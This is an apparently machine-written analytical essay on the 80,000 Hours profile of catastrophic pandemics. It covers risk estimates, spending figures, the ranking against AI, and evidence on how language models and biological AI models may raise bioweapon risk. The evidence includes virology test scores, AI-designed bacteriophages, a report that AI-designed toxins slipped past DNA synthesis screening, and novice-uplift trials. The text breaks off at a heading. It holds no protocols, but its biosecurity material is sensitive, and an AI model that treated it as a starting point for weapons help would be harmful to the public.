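# The 80,000 Hours Problem Profile on Catastrophic Pandemics and AI-Enabled Bioweapons

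## What the profile is and where it ranks engineered pandemics

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that began in Oxford and gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. Its staff think that picking the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold (*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*), so they keep a public, ranked list of world problems. Most entries lead to a problem profile, an article that assesses the problem and says how a career could help with it.

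Engineered pandemics have ranked near the top of that list for years. The term covers any pandemic caused by a pathogen that people made or modified, whether it escapes by accident or is released on purpose. The argument for ranking them so high is that biotechnology is making it possible to cause pandemics worse than any in history, while few people work on preventing the very worst of them.

### Versions and authors

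80,000 Hours first wrote about pandemics in 2014 and published a biosecurity profile in 2016. Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replaced that profile with a much longer report, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. EA Forum's *Global catastrophic biological risk* lists its publication date as 9 March 2020. Lewis had written most of it before COVID-19. The version now online mentions the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, so someone edited it after publication.

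A shorter article for general readers, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, followed on 22 April 2020. A narration feed and an October 2022 audio version both credit Arden Koehler and Benjamin Hilton, but it is unclear whether both worked on the original text. By December 2023 the byline had become "The 80,000 Hours team". An update followed in January 2025, and 80,000 Hours had a substantially rewritten version online by 22 June 2026. PulseAugur, an aggregator, credits that version to Aaron Gertler in its entry *Pandemic prevention identified as critical global risk*, and a footnote in the new version lists Lewis as a contributor. A copy from 25 November 2026 has the same spending figures and comparison with AI.

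Lewis's report is still online as the "full report", so readers who follow the links will find estimates from both 2020 and 2026, which do not always measure the same thing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Lewis wrote about global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), biological events that could do great damage worldwide and jeopardize humanity's long-term future. He notes that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security instead defines them by whether a disaster would exceed the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control it. Lewis focuses on the long-term future because he writes as a longtermist, someone who thinks present decisions should give great weight to how humanity's long-run future goes.

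That question is hard to answer for any particular disaster, so Lewis uses the death of 10% of all people as a rough indicator, which he calls guesswork. In 2020 that would have meant about 780 million deaths. By the estimates he uses, the Black Death killed 20 to 75 million people, or about 10% of a much smaller world population. The 1918 influenza killed 2.5% to 5%, and COVID-19 killed a far smaller share than the 10% threshold.

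Lewis does not count antimicrobial resistance as an existential threat. The consultancy KPMG and the research institute RAND Europe modelled a worst case in which resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years and cut world GDP by 2% to 3.5%. Lewis thinks this is too pessimistic, partly because RAND assumed that every pathogen would become fully resistant to every antibiotic within 15 years. But he would exclude antimicrobial resistance even if the model were right, because humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its past, and losing them would be terrible but would not threaten the species' future. Saskia Popescu, whom Lewis cites, points out that many influenza deaths come from secondary bacterial infections, so widespread resistance could make a flu pandemic far deadlier. Lewis suspects that she means something different by "existential threat", but he concedes that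 she would probably disagree with the exclusion anyway.

A hundred million deaths is about 1.3% of the 2020 population, so a threshold of 1% would include antimicrobial resistance. Priority would then shift towards conventional public health, as Lewis says.

A higher threshold would also weaken the case for biosecurity. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 78 million survivors, more than the whole human population in prehistoric times, and they would have modern knowledge to rebuild with. Anyone confident that they would recover should worry mainly about extinction. Most of the biological risk above the 10% line falls short of extinction, so biosecurity would then rank lower relative to AI. Lewis is less confident, because a rebuilt civilisation might be worse than ours at handling the next danger, and one catastrophe might set off others. Still, 10% is close to the most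 favourable threshold for biosecurity, and the argument for choosing it is thin.

In its 2026 text, 80,000 Hours mostly drops the term GCBR and sets no threshold of its own. Its concern is the same, and it emphasizes pandemics that could kill more than half of the world's people.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours compares problems by how big they are, how little work already goes into them, and how much progress extra work would make. All three matter, because even a huge problem is a poor choice for a career if nobody can affect it or if other people have already taken the best opportunities.

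80,000 Hours cites estimates of a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 chance that a biological catastrophe will cause human extinction in the next century. It adds that a lesser catastrophe could still kill billions.

On neglectedness, Lewis first argues that we should expect underinvestment because most of the people who would gain from preventing a civilisation-ending pandemic live in other countries or do not exist yet, and no government answers to them. The spending figures are meant to confirm this, but they need clarification.

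In 2020, Lewis rated the problem's solvability cautiously, calling it "moderately tractable" and expecting no silver bullets. One of his examples was the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which then had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Its members cut their 2018 meeting short by a day for lack of money. This is good evidence that small sums could fill obvious gaps, but much weaker evidence that filling them would stop a determined state, since the Soviet Union ran a secret bioweapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the treaty.

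Lewis also used a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year on joint human and animal health measures would cut the likelihood of pandemics by 20%, for an annual return of 14% to 49%. He reworked the numbers and found that if the true reduction were 10%, the benefits would only match the costs. He thought the truth lay somewhere between these two estimates, which would still make the spending worthwhile. But the estimates cover pandemics in general, and it is unclear whether the spending would do much against a pathogen designed to evade existing defences.

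By 2026 the tone is more confident. 80,000 Hours now knows of several concrete interventions that it considers "very likely" to reduce catastrophic risk.

### What the spending figures count

80,000 Hours gives at least six spending figures for this problem across its pages, ranging from $1 billion to $130 billion. The figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
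|---|---|---|
| About $3 billion, planned for 2019 | US federal budget lines for biosecurity ($1.6 billion) and pandemic preparedness ($1.6 billion) | Lewis |
| $17 billion in 2019, $27 billion in 2026 | US biodefence, on a much wider count | 80,000 Hours |
| About $130 billion, estimated in April 2024 | World spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks | 80,000 Hours |
| About $1 billion a year, estimated in 2020 | World spending, discounted for how far it reduces GCBRs | Lewis |
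| $1–2 billion a year | World funding for preventing engineered pandemics | 80,000 Hours |
| Probably under $10 billion | World spending aimed at worst-case pandemics, of which philanthropy gives $1 billion to pandemic prevention | 80,000 Hours |

The two American figures for 2019 differ more than fivefold. Lewis counted two lines of a "health security" budget of about $14 billion, and warned that other lines were probably also relevant to biological risk. That whole budget is less than $17 billion, so the wider count presumably includes programmes outside it. The growth from $17 billion to $27 billion is nearly 7% a year before inflation, which is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' use of the word "only" to describe it.

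Lewis's $1 billion is the least intuitive entry because most of it comes from programmes with other aims. He weighted existing biosecurity spending by how much he guessed it helped against the worst events. For example, a system that detects small outbreaks will also detect large ones.

The judgment that the field is neglected depends almost entirely on that discount. The $1 billion estimate implies that less than 1% of the $130 billion the world spends on outbreaks addresses catastrophic risk. Counting 5% instead would give $6.5 billion, which is still under the career guide's $10 billion ceiling but would make the field several times less neglected. 80,000 Hours does not show how to choose between these discounts. Under any reasonable choice, the total is far below climate finance, which the career guide puts at about $1.6 trillion a year.

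### The place on the list

On the list page, 80,000 Hours describes advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016. This slightly overstates how pandemics ranked at the time. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 grouping labelled three areas "recommended": AI risk, prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs and which tries to work out how to do the most good. Every other area was "sometimes recommended". By 2020 Lewis's report carried the "recommended" label, and by 2021 80,000 Hours rated the problem a "highest priority area".

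In 2025, 80,000 Hours made two decisions that reorganised its list around AI. In April it chose to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can learn the range of tasks humans can, and 80,000 Hours thought it might arrive as early as 2030. The organisation stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AGI and warns that its views on them will become outdated. Pandemics are a partial exception, because 80,000 Hours gives extra priority to problems that may interact with AI and names bioweapons as an example.

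80,000 Hours then reorganised its list in June, as *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains. The staff merged separate categories into one ranking and folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict. They removed "meta" problems such as building effective altruism, which had proved hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help solve. They added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, reasoning that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power and keep it. They were unsure how likely or severe this was, but thought so few people worked on it that an extra person might do more good there than on AI takeover.

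A copy of the 80,000 Hours list in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), dated 22 January, ranks power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower. The order was the same on 3 March 2026, although the introduction's wording on when AGI might arrive had changed from "as soon as 2030" to "within the next decade". Pandemics seem to have ended up third because 80,000 Hours added a new AI problem above them, and it gave no sign that it now considered them less dangerous.

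### Pandemics against AI

Lewis wrote in 2020 that biological risk should be a more junior part of a longtermist's portfolio than AI, "but not massively more junior". The 2026 text similarly rates pandemics as somewhat less pressing than AI, but "probably not massively less pressing".

80,000 Hours judges that AI is more likely than biological threats to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery. It also considers AI safety more neglected, even though interest has grown rapidly since 2023. In favour of biosecurity, it points to established sciences and institutions and to wider agreement about what to do, whereas AI safety has competing paradigms. Those institutions make biosecurity easier to work on but also less neglected. 80,000 Hours also grants that AI risk is more speculative, because pandemics have already killed people on a vast scale.

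The ranking has not changed, but the argument from neglect has reversed. Lewis thought neglect favoured work on biology, because few of the people who cared most about the long-term future worked on it, but the 2026 text treats neglect as a reason to favour AI, because biosecurity as a whole is the bigger field. These claims can both be true because they compare different groups of people, and which comparison to use matters to someone choosing between the fields. 80,000 Hours tells readers not to decide by rank alone, and Lewis advised people with a particular aptitude for biosecurity to explore it before considering a switch to AI.

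The ranking also depends on assumptions that 80,000 Hours states. Without the focus on future generations and existential risk, the belief in transformative AI, and the willingness to bet on uncertain projects, factory farming and global health would rank higher. Without concern for animals as well, global health might come first. But 80,000 Hours thinks that if AGI arrived by 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top for the sake of people alive today.

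For biology, Lewis's arithmetic makes that last claim look doubtful. Counting only lives cut short and ignoring people not yet born, he put the cost of reducing existential biological risk at $1,500 to $26,000 per year of healthy life, which is competitive with health spending in rich countries. But the career guide says that the best global health charities can save a child's life for $3,000, or $60 a year if the child lives another fifty years. Lewis assumed a 1% risk over the century and left out pandemics that stop short of extinction, so a higher near-term risk from AI would narrow the gap, but it would have to improve his figure at least twenty-five-fold to close it.

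### The funding link

80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also a major funder of the kind of biosecurity work the profile recommends. 80,000 Hours discloses this funding in a footnote about Claire Zabel, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, whom Lewis also thanks for help with his report. The ranking draws partly on Coefficient Giving's research and advice, and the profile links to a form that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team uses to find recruits. None of this shows that money shaped the ranking, and 80,000 Hours ranks two problems above this one. But because of these ties, the two organisations' agreement about the importance of catastrophic pandemics should count as roughly one opinion.

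## How the profile estimates the risk

80,000 Hours starts with past pandemics and accepts that a natural one is very unlikely to end humanity. It then argues that engineered pathogens could be far worse, so humanity's long survival tells us little about the risk they pose. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show how large the engineered risk is, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

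### Natural pandemics

The profile describes four of the worst pandemics on record: the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, the Plague of Justinian, and the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas in the sixteenth century. The Plague of Justinian (541–542) killed about 3% of the world's people. The diseases carried to the Americas played a large part in the loss of about 80% of Mexico's native population. Some other groups lost as many as 98% of their people.

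These figures are rough. The 3% for the Plague of Justinian assumes about six million deaths, but *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives 25 million, or more than 10% of the world's population. Lewis doubts that this plague belongs on the list, because papyri, inscriptions and pollen from the period show little sign of a major disaster.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason for reassurance in *The Precipice* (2020). Humans have existed for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 10% chance of wiping out the species in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.9 to the power of 2,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹². At a risk of 0.001% per century, it would be about 98%. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), whom Lewis cites, used how long humans have survived to set an upper bound on natural extinction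 risk of 1 in 14,000 a year (about 0.7% a century). That bound is cautious, because even at that rate the chance of surviving 200,000 years is below one in a million.

This is weaker evidence about a collapse of civilisation than about extinction, and most of those centuries had no air travel, dense cities or antibiotics. But these modern changes would matter much here only if they had raised the risk enormously, and they may have lowered it. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that a repeat of the 1918 influenza would again kill tens of millions of people, but a much smaller share of the world's population, because the death rate among those infected would be about 90% lower. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging.

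### Why engineered pathogens are different

The survival argument works only for dangers that were present through all those centuries. Genetic engineering is about fifty years old. Even if it carried a 10% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving those fifty years, so the fact that we survived is almost no evidence about that risk.

Engineered pathogens may also be worse than natural ones, because evolution favours pathogens that reproduce well, not those that kill the most hosts, whereas a person could select for harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that no existing disease combines the highest lethality, the widest spread and resistance to countermeasures, though separate diseases come close to each extreme. Much of the disagreement about extinction is over whether anyone could combine these traits in one pathogen.

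80,000 Hours uses mirror bacteria as its example of a danger with no natural precedent. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making one. They included Nobel laureates and many who had been working towards mirror bacteria. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop such an organism, that it would have few natural predators, and that containing it would be extremely hard. Nobody can make one yet, but it might become possible in less than a decade.

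It is uncertain how bad a release of mirror bacteria would be. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that it would probably have more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic, but not necessarily more than 80%. He expects mirror bacteria to have large disadvantages outside animal hosts, so he imagines traces of them almost everywhere rather than a takeover of the whole ecosystem. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a post on the EA Forum, emphasises that the warning covers only mirror bacteria that feed on organic matter, and not mirror viruses, which could not use ordinary cells to reproduce. The case for caution does not depend on resolving the uncertainty about severity, because the scientists think the benefits of making mirror organisms are small and that safer methods could probably provide them.

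Mirror bacteria show that biotechnology can create entirely new dangers, but they are an odd model for an engineered pandemic because people would catch them mostly from soil, dust and plants. A common reason for doubting that disease could cause extinction is that it would have to spread from person to person into remote populations. That reason applies less to mirror bacteria, but the difference in how they spread also means we can learn little from them about how bad an engineered virus could be.

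### Accident or attack

80,000 Hours suspects that deliberate release is more dangerous than accidents, though it is unsure. Extremely destructive pathogens are presumably rare, so someone looking for one is more likely to find it than someone who is not. An attacker could also choose where to release it and then try again. But far more scientists mean well than mean harm, so accidents should be much more common.

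There is little data on pathogens, so Lewis compares accidents and attacks in other areas. Gun accidents hardly ever kill more than five people at once. Road accidents kill far more people than vehicle attacks do, but attacks account for a disproportionate share of the events with many victims. The deadliest event involving aircraft was a terrorist attack. He calls these analogies loose, and they are weaker still because a contagious pathogen, unlike a car crash, can spread whether it was released by accident or on purpose. The influenza strain that appeared in 1977 spread around the world, and its genetics are consistent with an origin in a faulty vaccine trial. None of the attacks that 80,000 Hours lists spread nearly as far.

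The consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed research on dangerous pathogens for the US government in 2015. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it rated deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents. The profile's greater concern about attacks is therefore a guess. This matters because, as *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* notes, the choice between strengthening treaties, laboratory safety and DNA synthesis screening depends on how much risk comes from each source.

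### Three models of extinction

Lewis took his main numerical estimates from three simple models in the 2017 paper. They cover laboratory research, terrorism and war.

The laboratory model starts with Gryphon's estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research starts a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that the US does a quarter of the relevant research. They also assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, which gives a risk of 0.00016% to 0.008% per century. Lewis's table has the same result but gives the starting figure as 0.01% to 0.2% a year, which would produce 0.0008% to 0.016% per century. The original paper confirms the result, so the starting figure in his table is wrong.

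The terrorism model uses a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by a constant factor. That factor is about three for biological and chemical attacks, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the extinction risk is 0.014% per century.

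For war, the exponent is −0.41, which implies that about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in a war that large, and a 10% chance that extinction follows. The resulting extinction risk is 0.005% per century.

Together, the models give a risk of about 0.02% to 0.03%, but the inputs are weak. The authors call their 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and both power laws extrapolate far beyond any recorded event. The terrorism model also seems to start from the wrong rate. Its formula begins with attacks that kill at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon counted between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. Using only fatal incidents would cut that model's estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 0.0003%.

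The models' estimates could also be far too low. They are based on the past, so they leave out advances in biotechnology, which the authors consider the main source of future risk. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that he now puts the risk of a catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, at least thirty times the three models' combined estimate. The difference comes from his judgment about where technology is going.

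### What forecasters and experts think

80,000 Hours says that perhaps the best estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked specialists in particular risks and experienced forecasters for the chances of various disasters by 2100. The forecasters included "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-term questions. The groups' median estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity ranged from about 1% to 3%. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters gave about 4% and the biological risk experts about 10%.

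The groups disagreed much more about extinction, for which the profile reports medians from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. According to JWS, a commenter on the philosopher David Thorstad's 2023 post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the superforecasters lowered their median from 0.1% to 0.01%, while the experts raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The gap between them grew from sevenfold to a hundredfold.

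In its summary, 80,000 Hours mentions only estimates greater than 1 in 10,000, even though its preferred source gives estimates as low as 1 in 50,000. The superforecasters' 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, so the 1 in 50,000 figure may come from a different question, perhaps the one about natural pathogens. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, puts the risk at 0.0002%, 15,000 times lower than Ord's 3%. He also warns that people have a long history of wrongly predicting the end of the world.

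| Estimate | Risk of extinction or existential catastrophe | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks | 2% (engineered pandemic) | By 2100 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, three models added | 0.02–0.03% | One century |
| Ord | 3% | By 2120 |
| Fodor | 0.0002% | By 2120 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | By 2100 |
| XPT experts | 1% | By 2100 |
| Snyder-Beattie, speaking to Wiblin | 1–3% | "Our lifetimes" |

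The higher estimates come mostly from people who already worried about these risks. The organisers of the 2008 survey did not test how well calibrated their respondents were or correct for who chose to answer. The XPT recruited experts who already worked on catastrophic risks, and about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters are not necessarily right, since their records come from questions that resolve within months or years, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades.

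### Thorstad's case against the high estimates

80,000 Hours recommends Thorstad's posts to readers who want a sceptical view. In his post on Ord, Thorstad argues that sceptics already accept most of the evidence in *The Precipice*. They agree that laboratories leak pathogens, that biotechnology is becoming cheaper, and that the Soviet Union had a huge weapons programme, but he argues that these facts don't justify a 1 in 30 estimate of existential catastrophe. Gryphon's thousand-page review modelled nothing worse than 80 million deaths. Ord asks what would happen if a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas, could create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that questions are not arguments. He also disputes the claim, made by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

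Thorstad is right that Ord never derives his 3% estimate, but his own argument is weaker where he uses present evidence to judge future technology. In the comments on *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Steven Byrnes points out that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet. Vasco Grilo replies that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. Both points are fair, but neither provides a way to estimate the risk.

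Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. Another commenter, who checked one part of the series, found that this claim was based on two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four experts. The XPT experts' 1% is much closer to Ord's figure than to Fodor's, but the tournament did not survey a general sample of biologists or public health experts. Neither side has a representative survey of expert opinion.

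### Why a small risk could still matter

Even a very small chance of extinction could justify a lot of spending if future generations count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that extinction would cost about 10¹⁶ years of life, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in 1.6 million years. They consider a $250 billion programme to improve human and animal health systems over a century, and assume that it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its starting value. The cost of saving a year of life is then:

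$250 billion ÷ (chance of extinction × 10¹⁶ × 1%)

With the 2008 survey's 2%, this gives about $0.13. With the lowest result from the laboratory model, it gives $1,600.

Nearly all of that benefit goes to people who do not exist yet. Lewis left them out and got $1,500 to $26,000, but he assumed a 1% risk and a somewhat cheaper programme. With the superforecasters' 0.01% risk, the same calculation gives $150,000 to $2.6 million. Similarly, when Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits, the survey's estimates gave $770 to $52,000, but their own three models gave $110,000 to $16 million, above the $100,000 they treat as a reasonable limit for health spending in rich countries. So for people who care mainly about the present generation, the argument from extinction works only if the risk is close to 1% per century.

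In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad also objects that the larger calculation leaves out every other threat to humanity. Preventing one catastrophe is worth much less if another will probably follow. Ord puts total existential risk this century at about one in six. If that risk continued, humanity could expect about six more centuries instead of 16,000, and the cost per year of life would rise from between $0.13 and $1,600 to between roughly $330 and $4.3 million. Thorstad also questions the assumption of a large, stable population, since many demographers expect the population to start falling around 2100.

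In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects these conclusions, starting from the possibility of as many as 10⁵² future people. The best reply, which doesn't need a number that large, is that risk may be unusually high now and fall once humanity has learned to manage dangerous technologies. Even a 1% chance that risk falls to almost nothing would restore about 1% of the original value, at a cost of roughly $13 to $160,000 per year of life. Thorstad answers that the dangerous period would have to be short and the later fall in risk enormous, and that nobody has given good reasons to expect either. This is a strong objection to being confident in such a future, but a weaker objection to giving it a 1% chance.

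### The case without extinction

A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without threatening the species, and the XPT groups' estimates of the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10% of humanity differed only about threefold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not estimate the value of preventing a pandemic of that size. Their cost table has no category between disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction.

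The paper's formula can supply the missing estimate. Suppose there is a 1% to 3% chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people, each of whom loses fifty years of life. If the $250 billion programme reduced that chance by 1% in relative terms, as the paper assumes for extinction, each year of life saved would cost about $21,000 to $63,000. If it reduced the chance by 20%, as the paper assumes for smaller outbreaks, the cost would be about $1,000 to $3,000.

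By this estimate, preventing catastrophic pandemics is good value for rich governments even if extinction is impossible and future generations are given no weight. But saving a year of life this way still costs much more than the roughly $100 that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates for the best global health charities. To rank pandemics above global health, 80,000 Hours must either count the value of future generations or find interventions at least ten times as cost-effective as this programme.

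## How AI changes the risk of biological weapons

The cost estimates above depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is, and AI may be making one more likely. Lewis wrote his report before language models were much use in a laboratory, but AI fits easily into the report's model of who could misuse biology.

In Lewis's model, each way of causing harm is at first so difficult that only the most sophisticated actors, such as states, can use it. As technology spreads, each method becomes easier, until almost any bad actor can use it. A state programme tends to be far more dangerous than one person's scheme, but there are far more people than states. Lewis therefore expected most of the risk to come from sophisticated actors at first and to shift over time towards unsophisticated ones.

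He also supposed that every danger eventually passes and that the number of dangers is finite, so the total risk rises and later falls. He only sketched this idea and gave no dates or probabilities. The later fall is the least certain part, since it seems to require eventual defences against every danger, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Two kinds of AI

In its 2026 text, 80,000 Hours says that AI progress "may be increasing" the risk of a biological catastrophe. It describes two ways this could happen, which match a distinction the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew in 2023. General-purpose large language models (LLMs), such as Claude and GPT, could give more people the knowledge to cause harm. Biological AI models, trained on data such as protein or genome sequences, could help already skilled people make something more harmful than they could have made before.

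In Lewis's terms, LLMs make the barrier fall faster, while biological AI models add new dangers that only sophisticated actors can currently create. 80,000 Hours agrees that AI models of proteins are still mostly useful to highly skilled people.

### The virology test

80,000 Hours' main evidence about LLMs is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Each describes a problem and lists four to ten statements about it. Test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess on a question with four statements would succeed about one time in sixteen.

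*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their specialities.

80,000 Hours notes that the models in that study are several generations old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that newer models score higher.

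| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| Best teams of experts | About 40% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 57.8% |

Astra's score is the highest SecureBio had seen, and it excludes questions the model refused to answer. When OpenAI ran the test itself, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right.

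Progress on other tests is more uneven. Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's test about human pathogens and worse on a broader biology test (61.6% versus 67.6%). On OpenAI's questions about published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct, compared with 54% for a strong human expert.

OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological risk as a precaution, because it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It does not give Astra its top rating, "Critical", which would mean the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a human. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that rating.

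A model that scores high on the virology test clearly knows a lot, but the score doesn't show how much the model would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The experts who took the test work with viruses for a living and still got nearly four in five questions wrong, so people can evidently do this work without being able to answer most of the questions.

### AI-designed viruses and DNA orders

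Weber (2026) reports in *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* that scientists at Stanford used biological AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They built the designs and got 16 new viruses, some of which killed bacteria better than their natural relatives do.

As Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, the study describing these viruses had been online as a preprint since September 2025. The headlines in August 2026, when the study appeared in *Science*, were about the same work and not a second breakthrough.

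The viruses are more than 90% similar to known viruses, so 80,000 Hours overstates the difference when it says they "differed substantially" from anything in nature. The viruses are also harmless to people, and the researchers chose not to train the model on viruses that infect plants or animals.

Nobody knows how well the same approach would work for viruses that infect people. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it, or whether more general data would be enough. If general data is enough, keeping dangerous data out of training will not help much. Berke also said that nobody has a good sense of how quickly early signs of design ability might turn into the full ability. Guerra argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that there is still time to build defences before AI-enabled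 bioweapons become "demonstrably effective".

80,000 Hours also cites tests of DNA synthesis screening, the checks that many sellers of made-to-order DNA run on customers' orders. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past these checks, and software fixes soon followed. The finding exposed a gap in screening, but it is weak evidence that AI can design a pandemic pathogen, because toxins do not spread from person to person and are simpler than viral genomes.

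LLMs and biological AI models are also starting to become less separate. SecureBio tested whether LLMs could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce usable protein designs within the limits of the task. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the leading AI companies, warns that combining the two kinds of AI may create abilities that don't show up when developers test each one alone. If LLMs can run the specialist tools, people without specialist training may be able to use them too.

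### From knowledge to a weapon

The main objection to all this evidence is that knowing how to make a weapon is different from being able to make one. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down, and on organisations in which specialists can work together. 80,000 Hours cites Ouagrham-Gormley only in a footnote, but it concedes there that practical problems hindered many state and non-state programmes, and that advances in biotechnology probably do less to remove those problems. It also recommends a more recent sceptical piece, *Omniscience is not omnipotence*, whose title summarises the objection well.

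*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is a research review by Peppin and colleagues at Cohere, Stanford and elsewhere. It found that the studies were at an early stage and often speculative, and that the AI systems of the time did not seem to pose an immediate risk. That conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but the review predates the virology test and the best trial of what novices can do with AI.

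That trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best LLMs then available, without the usual safety filters.

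Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The LLM group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, or more than doubled it.

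So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success on the core tasks. More practised users might also have got more from the models, since 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Today's models are also better than the ones tested. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Someone working in secret would face many obstacles that the trial left out.

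LLMs help novices much more on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 people with a technical background on programming tasks. Participants with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without, though LLMs working alone did even better. That gain, compared with perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory, is roughly what we would expect from Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

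### Who gains most from AI

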